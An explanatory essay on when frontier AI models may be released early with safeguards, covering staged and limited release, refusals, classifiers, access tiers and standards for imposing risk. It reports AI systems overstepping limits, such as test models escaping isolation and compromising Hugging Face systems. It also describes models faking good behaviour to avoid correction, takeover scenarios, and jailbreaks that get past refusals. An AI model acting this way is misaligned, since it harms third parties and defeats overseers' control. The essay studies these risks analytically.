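# When is it justified to release frontier AI early with safety controls?

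## What counts as an early release, and which controls can accompany it?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model with capabilities at or near the highest reached so far. A few companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each time a company finishes a new one, it has to decide who may use it, when, and under what restrictions. These restrictions are called safeguards or safety controls. They include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, checking users' identities, and protecting the model against theft.

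Companies often cite safety controls when they release a model stronger than any competitor's. For example, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 publicly in June 2026, it acknowledged that the model could do serious damage if misused and justified the release by pointing to new safeguards. Whether such an argument succeeds depends partly on what "early" means and partly on what each control can do.

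### GPT-2 and the first staged release

Much of the vocabulary comes from OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs of text. When OpenAI announced the model in February 2019, it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. OpenAI held back the larger versions for fear that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

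OpenAI at first withheld the full model. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought this was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt. OpenAI didn't start using the term "staged release" until May.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own account, gives two reasons for releasing GPT-2 in stages over nine months. Findings from a smaller model could inform the decision on the next, and other people would have time to adjust. Researchers could work on countermeasures, and the public could learn to trust written text a little less. Four universities and institutes studied the model during that time, under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. OpenAI reported in November that one partner had shown extremists could retrain GPT-2 to produce propaganda. But when researchers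 at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's output, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the version already public scored 6.72, so the last step added little credibility. OpenAI had seen people discuss misusing the model but had found no strong evidence that anyone had done so.

### Three ways for a release to be early

People call a release "too early" when it comes before rivals offer anything comparable, before testing has settled the main risks, or before the people who would have to cope with the model's effects have had time to prepare. A release can be early in one of these senses without being early in the others.

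OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, after nine months of testing and after others had released larger language models. Its best detector recognised about 95% of the model's text, but OpenAI had written in August that a detector in real use would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% or more. Anyone who thought reliable detection should come first could still fairly call the release early.

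A release can be early in one sense but not in another. A company that catches up with the leader half a year later but skips safety tests is late to market and early relative to testing. Another company might exhaustively test a model with strong hacking skills and know how dangerous it is, but release it before hospitals and utilities have fixed the software flaws it can find.

An argument that answers one of these complaints may not answer the others. If a rival will publish a similar model next month, that affects how much difference the release makes, but the tests are still unfinished. No amount of testing rules out every surprise, so it is reasonable to call the main risks "settled" once further testing would be unlikely to change the decision.

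### The steps from internal use to open weights

Release also comes in degrees. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, with the developer losing control as access widens. Four steps matter most for frontier models.

| Step | Who can use the model | Can the developer still change or withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | The developer's own staff | Yes |
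| Limited release | Outside users whom the developer selects | Yes, so long as the model runs on systems the developer controls |
| General release | Anyone who signs up or pays | Yes, for all users at once |
| Open-weight release | Anyone who downloads the weights | No |

A developer that keeps a model inside the company instead of releasing it still runs some risk. Developers use their strongest models to write code, generate training data and evaluate other models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes three risks: an insider could abuse the model, an outsider could steal it, and a faulty or compromised model could plant weaknesses in code or corrupt its successor's training data. These risks are largely hidden from outsiders. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), most legal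 duties begin only when a company releases a system externally, although California's law SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use.

In both limited and general release, users send requests to a model they never possess. The researcher Toby Shevlane called this structured access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises the idea as a controlled interface that lets the developer enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access. Anthropic, for example, suspended access to Claude Fable 5 for everyone after launch and later restored it.

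Selected users can still share their credentials or screens, as Solaiman points out. And a developer that switches a model off cannot take back what people have already got from it, including answers that a competitor has collected to train its own model (a practice called distillation).

Open-weight release is different in kind because a company can open a closed model at any time, but nobody can recall the weights once they are out. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), the developer cannot see who uses the model or for what, users can strip out the safeguards, and a later fix reaches only those who install it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats the spread of risk after such a release as international and irreversible.

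Open release has considerable benefits too. Outside researchers can inspect an open model properly, hospitals can run it without sending patient data elsewhere, and speakers of neglected languages can adapt it. Tse and colleagues also note that the largest models take so much computing power and skill to run and retrain that mainly well-resourced groups could misuse them. This limits the risk somewhat, but perhaps not by much, since one such group can remove the safeguards and share the modified model.

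These steps also explain why "staged release" no longer means what it did in 2019. Each stage of GPT-2's release published the weights of a stronger model, and none could be undone. Most leading American models now stay on systems their developers control, and the term has no precise definition for these models, according to the forum post *Staged release*. It may mean releasing a weaker version first, giving a few users access first, or switching off some of the model's functions. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) also uses the term for offering hosted access for a while before publishing the weights.

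After a bad surprise, the developer of a hosted model can reverse its last release decision, whereas with GPT-2 the surprise could only inform the next one. The post is still sceptical that staging adds much if a company already tests well before release and catches misuse afterwards. It says staging matters more where those defences are poor, and judges that no laboratory was yet doing all of them very well.

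### Misuse and misalignment

Controls have to address two different dangers, misuse and misalignment. Misuse is harm that people do with a model's help, such as breaking into a bank. Misalignment is a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend, which can do damage even when every user is honest. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, separates both from ordinary mistakes and from structural risks, for which no single person or system is to blame. It proposes that developers counter misuse by testing for dangerous abilities and restricting access to them, and that they start on misalignment by trying to oversee the model's behaviour well enough to correct it.

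Progress on alignment can increase the risk of misuse, because a model that reliably does what its user wants will do so for a terrorist too. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse for reasons like this, though they think the conflict is avoidable in principle. A company that calls its model "safe" may therefore have shown only that the model is aligned, or only that it is hard to misuse, when readers would assume both.

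### The main safeguards

Refusal training changes the model itself. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers train it further on examples of dangerous requests met with a refusal, and reward the answers that human or AI judges prefer. The model learns to decline, but the method is weak because the dangerous information remains in the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards) may reword a forbidden request or split it into steps, and that retraining on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo the refusals altogether.

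Refusals address misuse. Developers use the same training methods to address misalignment by instilling the goals they want, but failures there are harder to detect. A model may learn a different goal that happened to score well in training, or behave well to avoid being changed.

Some developers filter the training data to try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as particularly useful against misuse of open-weight models, because a model that never learned something is harder to retrain for harm. The drawback is that much of the biology that would help a poisoner also helps people who make vaccines.

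Classifiers are AI systems, separate from the main model, that check requests or answers and block or reroute the dangerous ones. In Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the current version, a flagged question on cybersecurity or biology often goes to a less capable model. Classifiers mainly address misuse. They stop some harmless questions, and they can miss a harmful project that someone has split into innocent-looking pieces and spread over several accounts. A probe is a type of classifier that needs less computation and reads the model's internal activity instead of its words. It may therefore detect deception that doesn't show in the output, which makes it relevant to misalignment as well. Developers generally have to retrain probes for every new model.

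Access tiers let the developer decide who gets which abilities. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Claude Fable and Claude Mythos as the same underlying model. The public gets Fable, with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and organisations that pass a check can apply for Mythos. Tiers address misuse only, since checking a user's identity reveals nothing about the model's aims. The nearest equivalent for misalignment is to restrict what the model can access or do. A developer can require a person to approve certain actions, or run the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment with little or no access to networks and files.

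Developers can monitor a model's activity over time. Anthropic keeps Fable traffic for 30 days by default so that it can look for attacks spread over many requests that no single check would catch. It can then close accounts or repair a weak classifier. This gives customers less privacy. Developers can also address misalignment by monitoring their own AI agents' actions and written reasoning. But monitoring can be vulnerable to attack. Charnock and colleagues mention that David Rein, of the evaluation group METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

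The other controls depend on keeping the weights secure. If someone steals the weights, access tiers and monitoring stop working at once, and the theft amounts to an open-weight release that the developer never chose. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, and by Solaiman's account the weights leaked 12 days later. The main risk from theft is misuse, but a misaligned model with privileged access inside the company might also reach its own weights, so the same security measures have to work against the model.

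None of these controls is dependable alone, so developers combine them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attacks on safeguards were succeeding less often than before, but still at a relatively high rate. Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If a developer uses a second copy of the model as a classifier, one prompt may fool both. The available layers also depend on the stage of release. Once the weights are public, the developer can count only on controls built into the model, and users can remove even those by retraining it.

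Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. In the usual sequence, as the Frontier Model Forum describes it, the developer first tests whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. If it has, the developer adds those safeguards, tests them, and judges whether the residual risk is acceptable. That judgement always concerns a particular step, because a risk that is tolerable with two hundred vetted users may be intolerable with the whole public. It also involves comparing that step with releasing the model later, to fewer people, or with tighter controls. The question for any such decision is therefore whether the developer may release this model to these users now, given the safeguards and the residual risk.

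## What is gained by releasing early, and what is gained by waiting?

Releasing a model "early" here means releasing it ahead of testing or of society's preparations, not ahead of rivals. While a company holds back a finished model, its customers still have the previous one, so a month's delay deprives them only of what the new model does better for that month. They lose almost nothing if it writes slightly smoother emails, but they could lose a lot if it helps doctors find treatments. The delay gives the developer a month to look for faults and repair its safeguards, and gives everyone else a month to prepare.

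### The case for releasing early

The simplest argument for releasing early is that people benefit sooner. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, mentions faster scientific discovery, new businesses and help finding treatments for diseases.

Early release also gives defenders better tools. A model that can break into a bank's systems can also show the bank's security staff the weakness it found. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy paper from October 2026, describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage. OpenAI expects attacks that use AI to become far more common within months, as models around the world improve. If so, a defender who gets the tool half a year late may get it after the attackers do.

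Real use also reveals faults that tests miss. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice once in a million conversations. A trial of 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of finding a case. A service that handles ten million conversations a day will produce about ten cases daily, and somebody may notice and report them. But in each case a real user receives dangerous advice, so learning this way is acceptable only when a single failure does limited harm.

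The last argument for early release is that schools, courts and security teams can adjust a little at a time if a slightly better model comes out every few months. If a company instead releases two years of progress at once, they have to adjust to all of it suddenly. But small steps help only if they are far enough apart. A school that needs a year to change its exams gains little from small improvements every two months.

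### Iterative deployment at OpenAI

OpenAI combines these arguments in a doctrine it calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a series of improving models and uses what it learns from each one to make the next one safer. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risk, OpenAI (2023) credited its experience with iterative deployment for improving its safety procedures.

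OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, gives a safety argument for releasing models early. The company once expected artificial general intelligence, a system that can match people at nearly any mental task, to arrive in one sudden jump. In that case, developers could learn little about the dangerous system from today's models, and could practise only by treating weak models with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI says this is why it withheld GPT-2. It now expects a continuous series of more useful systems, and says that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety" because developers can use each model to prepare for the next.

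Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research and a co-author of its GPT-2 report, accused the company of rewriting its history. He has a point, since OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages to gain two of the benefits it now claims for iterative deployment: learning from each model and giving people time to adjust.

Brundage also argued that the 2025 post biases OpenAI towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. This seems a little harsh. OpenAI wrote in the same post that a model's risks might one day be unacceptable even relative to its benefits, in which case it might limit the model to trusted users. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also commits it not to deploy a model with "High" dangerous capabilities until it has "sufficiently" minimised the risks. But OpenAI's leaders decide what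 is sufficient, so it is still fair to worry, as Brundage does, about whether they favour release when the evidence is unclear.

OpenAI restated the doctrine in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), after trouble with a model built to work alone for long periods. Earlier models tended to give up when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept trying. It misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access.

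Using the model revealed what testing had missed, as the doctrine predicts, but the users were OpenAI's own staff, working under close monitoring. The episode is good evidence for limited, reversible use but doesn't show much about whether the general public has to be involved. It also counts somewhat against the idea that each model prepares developers for the next, since experience with the earlier models had not prepared OpenAI for this one.

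OpenAI still holds that it should learn from how people use its models, but it now asks for more precautions before a model reaches any users. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) acknowledges that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they improve. OpenAI had by then slowed its training and put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on hold. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) goes further and proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. By the end of November, OpenAI was calling it imperative to keep building smarter AI while also calling for limits on how far AI may surpass people.

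### The gap between internal and public models

A company that delays general release usually goes on developing new models and using them internally. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 post on the blog AI Futures Notes, is about what happens next. Its author worries about two outcomes: a misaligned AI takes over the world, or an AI does so on behalf of one person or a small group. The argument goes roughly like this:

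1. A company finishes a model and puts it to work on AI research. The public has no access to it.
2. The model builds a more capable successor, and in doing so it helps to determine what the successor will aim at.
3. The cycle repeats until some successor is capable of taking over if the company releases it.
4. A safety check before general release now comes too late. The successor may fake good behaviour in tests, outmanoeuvre the people who want to hold it back, or escape. Someone may steal it. Or the company may release it anyway, because it is extremely useful and rivals are close.
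5. The time to intervene was therefore earlier, when the company first let a model automate AI research. Delaying general release does nothing about that.
6. Meanwhile the delay does harm. Outsiders see only older models, so they understand less and react later. A few people hold abilities that nobody else has. Society also goes without the new model's help in research on AI safety, and in reasoning and coordinating better.

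The author concludes that companies shouldn't delay general release unless they also slow development and internal use. The author also recommends that companies publicly release models that can nearly or fully automate AI research before using them for that research.

The first five steps show, at most, that delaying general release is not enough. The sixth is needed to show that a delay makes things worse, and it depends on what people would do with earlier access. The author cites *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario from the AI Futures Project in which only the leading company and a few officials see the rapid progress and nobody acts effectively. The scenario illustrates the argument but isn't evidence for it. People with earlier access might just as easily try the new model, find it useful, and carry on as before.

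Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it gets stronger as AI speeds up research. The gap between the company's internal models and what the public can use depends on the length of the delay and on how fast the internal models improve. If AI assistance doubles the rate of progress, the same four-month delay leaves the public twice as far behind.

One objection to early release is misuse. By one assessment, delaying the first models with a real chance of enabling a catastrophe would probably reduce misuse in the short term. On this view, the effect over the next one to five years is unclear, because general release also teaches people about the risks and equips more defenders, and beyond that delay is probably bad. To limit near-term misuse, it might even be best to deliberately ensure that defenders always have much better models than attackers. But this would be expensive and take discipline,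 and society would be less ready if a much stronger model then came out suddenly.

The author thinks the biggest objection to general release is plausibly that it speeds up AI research everywhere. Rivals can use the model to do their research, or train their own models on its answers. Both leave less time to prepare and shrink the leader's lead. A developer can try to block these uses, as Anthropic had begun to do, but the author claims only that such safeguards might reduce the effect. The author also allows that delaying general release might turn out to be a first step towards delaying internal use, in which case it could be worth the drawbacks.

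The author is "far from confident" that policies which delay release do net harm, and says they could easily change their mind. Around June, they also tentatively thought that Anthropic should have released Claude Mythos soon after training it, since they saw little risk of global catastrophe from models at that level. By August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had written in *The Defender's Window* that his company had underestimated its models' real-world hacking abilities. OpenAI's mistake is a reason to put less weight on anyone's estimate, though it doesn't prove that the author was wrong about Anthropic's model.

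The evaluation group METR had already made the first half of this case in January 2025. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* contrasts AI with cars and toys, which it makes sense to test before sale because they mainly endanger the customer. A powerful AI model can endanger the public before it has any customers, through theft, misuse by staff or misalignment. METR adds that theft is harder to undo than the other two. A company can end the risks of use by withdrawing the model from the public or by no longer using it internally, but somebody can steal the weights for as long as the company keeps them.

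METR thinks that testing before release is probably necessary. It also wants companies to test earlier, secure their models before they build stronger ones, and tell the public about dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't conclude that they should release sooner. Disclosure could provide some of the benefits that AI Futures Notes attributes to release. If a company reports what its internal model can do, legislators can respond without criminals getting access to the model. The author would probably answer that people learn a model's real abilities by using it, and that a written report will never attract as much attention as a release. That seems right, but a report might be enough for the officials who have to act.

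An incident in the summer of 2026 supports METR's main point. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills internally, with safeguards reduced to show their full ability. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and, by OpenAI's account, compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had told them to target it. Withholding the models from the public did not protect Hugging Face.

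### The case for waiting

To close a security hole, someone has to find it, the software's maintainers have to write a fix, and everyone who runs the software has to install it. An attacker needs only one system without the fix. So if attackers and defenders get a new hacking model on the same day, the attackers will often be ready first. A delay can let the defenders catch up, but it helps them much less if they don't have the model during that time.

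A developer that holds a model back today can still release it next month, but it can't undo the harm from a release that went wrong. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". Here, that value depends on whether the developer will learn anything by waiting.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a month of general use brings 10 units of benefit. There is a 5% chance that the safeguards have a flaw that would cause 1,000 units of harm, and another month of testing would have a 50% chance of finding it. Waiting gives up 10 units of benefit and prevents 0.05 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 25 units of harm on average, so the developer should wait. If the tests had only a 10% chance of finding the flaw, waiting would prevent 5 units of harm and wouldn't be worth it. A developer that asks for more time should therefore be able to say what it will do with it, and critics who call for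 a delay need some reason to think that the extra time would change something.

Withdrawing a hosted model, as Anthropic temporarily did with Claude Fable 5, is a partial substitute for waiting to release it. But withdrawal gets harder as companies build products on the model, hospitals and offices arrange their work around it, and the developer comes to need the income. After a year, a developer may want proof of serious harm before switching the model off, even though a well-founded doubt would have been enough to delay the launch. Withdrawal works best in the first few weeks, which is a reason to watch a new model most closely then.

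### Biological and cyber risk

The value of a delay depends on what defenders can do with the time, which differs considerably between biology and computer security. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that the balance between attack and defence is probably worse in biology than in computer security, but that refusals can reduce biological risk more easily without hurting defenders. Both claims are plausible.

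Once a programmer has written a software fix, millions of computers can install it within days. Defence against a new disease is much slower, because researchers have to design a vaccine, test it on people, manufacture it and get it to whole populations while the disease spreads. Two months' warning could let software companies fix many security flaws, but it would do little to improve the world's defences against a pandemic. Some hospitals and water utilities may need much longer than two months to fix their software, because they run old equipment that they rarely update.

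Refusals block more legitimate work in cybersecurity than in biology. Security engineers and attackers both ask a model whether code has a vulnerability and how someone could exploit it, so a developer that blocks these questions blocks both groups. In biology, comparatively few people need detailed help with dangerous pathogens, and many of them work at institutions whose identity a developer can check. The developer can refuse this help to the public and offer it to those institutions, with fairly little effect on anyone else. The refusals have to be narrow, or they will interfere with ordinary medical research.

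When the risk is biological, the developer should hold the model back until its safeguards work, but it gains little by waiting longer in the hope that society will be ready for an attack. Cyber safeguards also limit what defenders can do with the model, so for cyber risk there is a better case for giving defenders access before everyone else.

### Which delays reduce which risks

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described several delays. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough. It had also limited its own use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic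 had put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Anthropic would also now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

Delaying training and delaying release address different dangers, but they are easy to confuse. Johnson's article, for example, presents the six-week training delay as a delay to release.

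| What the developer delays | What this reduces | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| General release | Misuse by the public; use of the model by rivals | Theft, misuse by staff and misaligned behaviour inside the company; the gap grows if development continues |
| Use by its own staff | Misuse by staff; harm from misaligned agents inside the company | Theft of the weights |
| Use of the model to build its successors | The chance that a flawed model shapes later ones; the speed of improvement | Theft, and harm from every other use of the model |
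| Training | All the risks of the new model, including theft, until training begins | The risks of existing models |

A developer that fears misuse by the public has good reason to delay general release. If it fears that the model is misaligned, it should restrict its own use first, because inside the company the model has access to code, computing power and the next model's training. A company that says a model is too dangerous to release, while thousands of copies of it write the company's software, needs to explain why the danger doesn't apply to internal use. Sometimes it can, because a risk that comes purely from criminals asking for help is much smaller among a company's own staff.

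Limited release can capture most of the benefit of general release when a few people can act on behalf of everyone else. A small number of programmers maintain software that runs on millions of computers, so if they get a model first, they can fix that software for everyone. Project Glasswing (Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos) and Trusted Access for Cyber (OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders) both rely on this. Sometimes the developer needn't share the model at all. In 2025, OpenAI raised the option of releasing things an AI has made instead of the AI itself. A software fix could be released this way.

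Limited release works less well when the benefit depends on large numbers of users. A few hundred partners are unlikely to run into a one-in-a-million fault, and they can't do much to show the public what AI can now do. Access also doesn't help everyone who has it. TechInformed reports that hospitals, school districts and water utilities often lack the capacity to run frontier cyber models themselves. OpenAI plans to reach them through security contractors, but that makes the contractors responsible for more of the oversight, and attackers already abuse the remote-management tools that such firms use. *Beware delaying public deployment* guesses that limited release misses most of the benefits of general release. This is probably right about public awareness but too pessimistic about repairing software.

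A limited release also needs a condition for widening access. For a hacking model, the condition might be that maintainers have fixed the most serious vulnerabilities it found, or that the developer's classifiers reliably stop attacks. Without one, the head start for defenders can become a lasting privilege for the company and its chosen partners, and the gap between internal and public models keeps growing.

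## How much remaining risk may a developer impose on people who have not agreed to it?

Testing and waiting can lower the risk of a release, but no safeguard removes all of it, and much of the remaining risk falls on people who never chose it. For example, a patient whose hospital loses its records in an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that people take risks, run them or impose them on others, and that it matters morally whether someone risks their own life or a stranger's.

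An invented example shows how far the main standards for imposing risk can differ. Suppose a new model, with its safeguards in place, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills one million people. It is also expected to save about 500 lives, for example by helping doctors. Assume no rival would have created the same risk anyway.

| Standard | Calculation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit must exceed expected harm | 1,000,000 deaths ÷ 10,000 = 100 expected deaths, against 500 lives saved | Passes |
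| Nobody's own risk of death may exceed 1 in a million | 100 expected deaths among 8 billion people = 1 in 80 million each | Passes |
| A disaster of this size may have a probability of at most 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 is 100 times too high | Fails |
| Benefits and risks must be fairly shared, or people must consent | Depends on who gets the benefits and who was asked | Open |

### Expected benefit and expected harm

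Comparing expected benefit with expected harm is appealing because it counts every life equally and requires critics of a release to account for the 500 people who would die without it.

Hansson accepts that this works well for large numbers of similar cases. If compulsory seat belts cut the expected road deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, about 100 fewer people will actually die each year, because chance evens out over so many accidents. Rare disasters don't average out in this way. The release in the example has an expected toll of 100 deaths, but it will almost certainly kill nobody, and otherwise it will kill a million people. A company that made a hundred such releases would save 50,000 lives and run a 1% risk of killing a million people.

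Someone could still reasonably prefer the option with the better average result. But they can't defend it as a safe way to save lives in the long run, because one bad outcome may outweigh all the earlier gains.

Hansson also objects that the calculation ignores who bears the risk. He imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only qualified repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or vent the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman goes in and ten if the gas is vented, so the calculation favours sending him. Hansson thinks a rational manager might still refuse to send the repairman, because it would be unfair to him. The same calculation could justify almost any risk to people who get nothing from an AI model, if the benefit to the company's customers were large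 enough.

The benefits are also hard to measure in practice. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how maritime regulators estimated an industry's benefits from company revenues. An AI company's revenue would be a poor measure of the value of a scientific breakthrough that everyone can use for free.

### A limit on each person's risk

A limit on individual risk would protect the repairman. Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, uses one. The 2026 draft of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* classes a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission instead aims for reactor accidents to add no more than 0.1% to the average neighbour's risk of sudden death from other accidents.

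These limits are meant for people who live near a power station, but an AI model on the internet can affect people anywhere. If everyone on Earth faced a 1 in a million risk of death a year, about 8,000 people would die each year on average. The release in the example would meet this limit even if its chance of disaster were 80 times higher, at 0.8%, and so would a model with a 1 in a million chance of killing everybody.

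Contractualism, a branch of moral philosophy, faces a related difficulty. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an action is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Contractualists compare individuals' complaints without adding them up, so they would not kill one person to spare ten million others slight discomfort.

Contractualists disagree about how to weigh risk. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) illustrates this with debris falling from aeroplanes. Suppose ten million people who never fly live under flight paths, and each has a 1 in a million chance of being severely injured. On the "ex ante" view, each person can object only to their own tiny risk, so flights may continue. On the "ex post" view, the complaint of whoever is hit counts in full, even though nobody knows yet who that will be. Since somebody will almost certainly be hit,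 this view would seem to prohibit air travel, along with much of ordinary life.

Endörfer applies the stricter ex post view in full only to foreseeable harm, where at least one person is nearly certain to suffer. In the invented release, there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance that anyone dies, so even an ex post contractualist may discount the complaint. A second invented model gives bad medical advice that exposes each person on Earth to a separate 1 in 80 million chance of death. It also causes 100 expected deaths, but some deaths are almost certain, so the victims' complaints count in full. The ex post view therefore gives a stronger objection to scattered deaths than to a possible catastrophe with the same expected toll.

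A disaster that kills a million people at once can also destroy the hospitals, governments and supply chains that the survivors depend on. Limits on the risk to each person are therefore worth having, but they need to be combined with a separate limit on the risk of disasters.

### A ceiling on disasters

For accidents at a nuclear site that kill 100 people or more, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) treats a total probability above 1 in 100,000 a year as unacceptable. Below 1 in 10 million a year, its inspectors don't ask for further improvements. If the risk from the hypothetical release all fell within one year, it would be ten times the upper limit. The disaster would also kill 10,000 times as many people as the smallest accident the limit covers.

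Aviation is stricter still, at least on paper. Koessler and her co-authors report that, under American guidance, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. The Federal Aviation Administration's *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) defines an "extremely improbable" failure as one not anticipated during the operating life of all aircraft of a given type. Under the airworthiness rule reprinted by CustomsMobile, no single failure may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

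The one-in-a-billion figure came from accident records. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that aircraft systems accounted for roughly four accidents in every ten million flight hours, and regulators aimed for fewer than one. They assumed that a large aircraft has about a hundred ways to fail fatally, so they divided that target by a hundred, which allows each type of failure a chance of one in a billion per flight hour.

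A ceiling on risk has two advantages over weighing risks against benefits. A developer can't justify exceeding it by predicting enormous benefits, which is tempting when the benefits are speculative. And if someone sets the ceiling in advance, the developer can't see its risk estimate and then decide that it is acceptable.

Any numerical limit on risk is somewhat arbitrary, which is the usual objection to setting one. Koessler and her co-authors cite a survey in which the acceptable probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country. But speed limits are also somewhat arbitrary, and few people conclude that there should be none.

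A more troubling objection is that a ceiling can forbid a very beneficial release. Suppose a model would save 100,000 lives and had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing the million-death disaster. The expected deaths are only ten, yet a ceiling of 1 in a million would block the release. Supporters of ceilings can set them higher where the benefits are greater, but the ceiling then starts to become a cost-benefit test again. It would be more honest to accept that a ceiling will sometimes block releases that would have saved lives, in return for protection against wrong estimates of benefit.

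It would also make more sense to set the ceiling per year and for all developers together than to set it for each release. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter", the highest probability of human extinction someone would accept in exchange for advanced AI. Aaronson put his own at 2% for AI development as a whole, and Häggström warns against applying such a number to each release. At 2% per release, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. Even the ceiling of 1 in a million, applied separately to a hundred releases, would allow a combined risk of about 1 in 10,000, which is the risk it was supposed to rule out.

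An AI developer that checks biological, cyber and misalignment risks one by one should also add them up. American regulators once limited the risks of a rocket launch separately, at 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast, but later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined.

### Fair shares and consent

Hansson instead starts from the view that everyone has a moral right not to be exposed to risk by others, and asks when something else overrides it. The right can't be absolute, because then nobody could drive a car through a town.

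If everyone affected by a risk had to consent to it, anyone could veto anyone else's car or coal fire, and Hansson predicts "a society of stalemates". Philosophers sometimes ask instead what people would agree to under fair conditions. Hansson replies that reasonable people follow different rules when they face uncertainty, and nobody has shown that they would converge.

Hansson then considers a series of rules. Allowing a risk whenever somebody benefits more than others lose would permit exploitation. Requiring each exposed person to benefit from each risk would stop almost all technology. Letting people exchange risks helps, so that you put up with my driving and I put up with yours, or one town lives with a factory whose products another town uses. But such a system might leave one class with nearly all the danger and barely any of the benefit. He therefore concludes that exposing a person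 to a risk is acceptable only as part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

In the invented example, how much risk the developer may impose depends on who gets the benefits. If the 500 lives saved are spread evenly over the world, each person has a 1 in 16 million chance of being saved and a 1 in 80 million chance of being killed. Everyone is more likely to be saved than killed, so the release looks fair. If the benefits go only to the richest billion, the other seven billion bear seven-eighths of the risk and get nothing from this release. That does not look fair, even though the total benefit is the same.

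Hansson's rule is vague. A company can always say that technological progress eventually benefits everyone, and he doesn't say how large a share is fair. He calls the rule preliminary, and Steigleder remarks in *Risk and Rights* that attempts to say which risks are compatible with people's rights are still only sketches. Still, a developer can act on the rule by funding security repairs for hospitals that will never be its customers, or by making useful medical tools available in poor countries. Under an expected-benefit test, sharing the same gains more fairly would make no difference.

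Häggström also rejects individual vetoes, but he argues that AI companies need democratic consent from the population. He wants well-informed voters and elections in which AI risk is a central issue, and in 2025 he saw neither. Elections can't secure every person's agreement, but they would let people contest the risk through a public authority instead of learning about it when a company announces a launch.

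### Risk thresholds for AI

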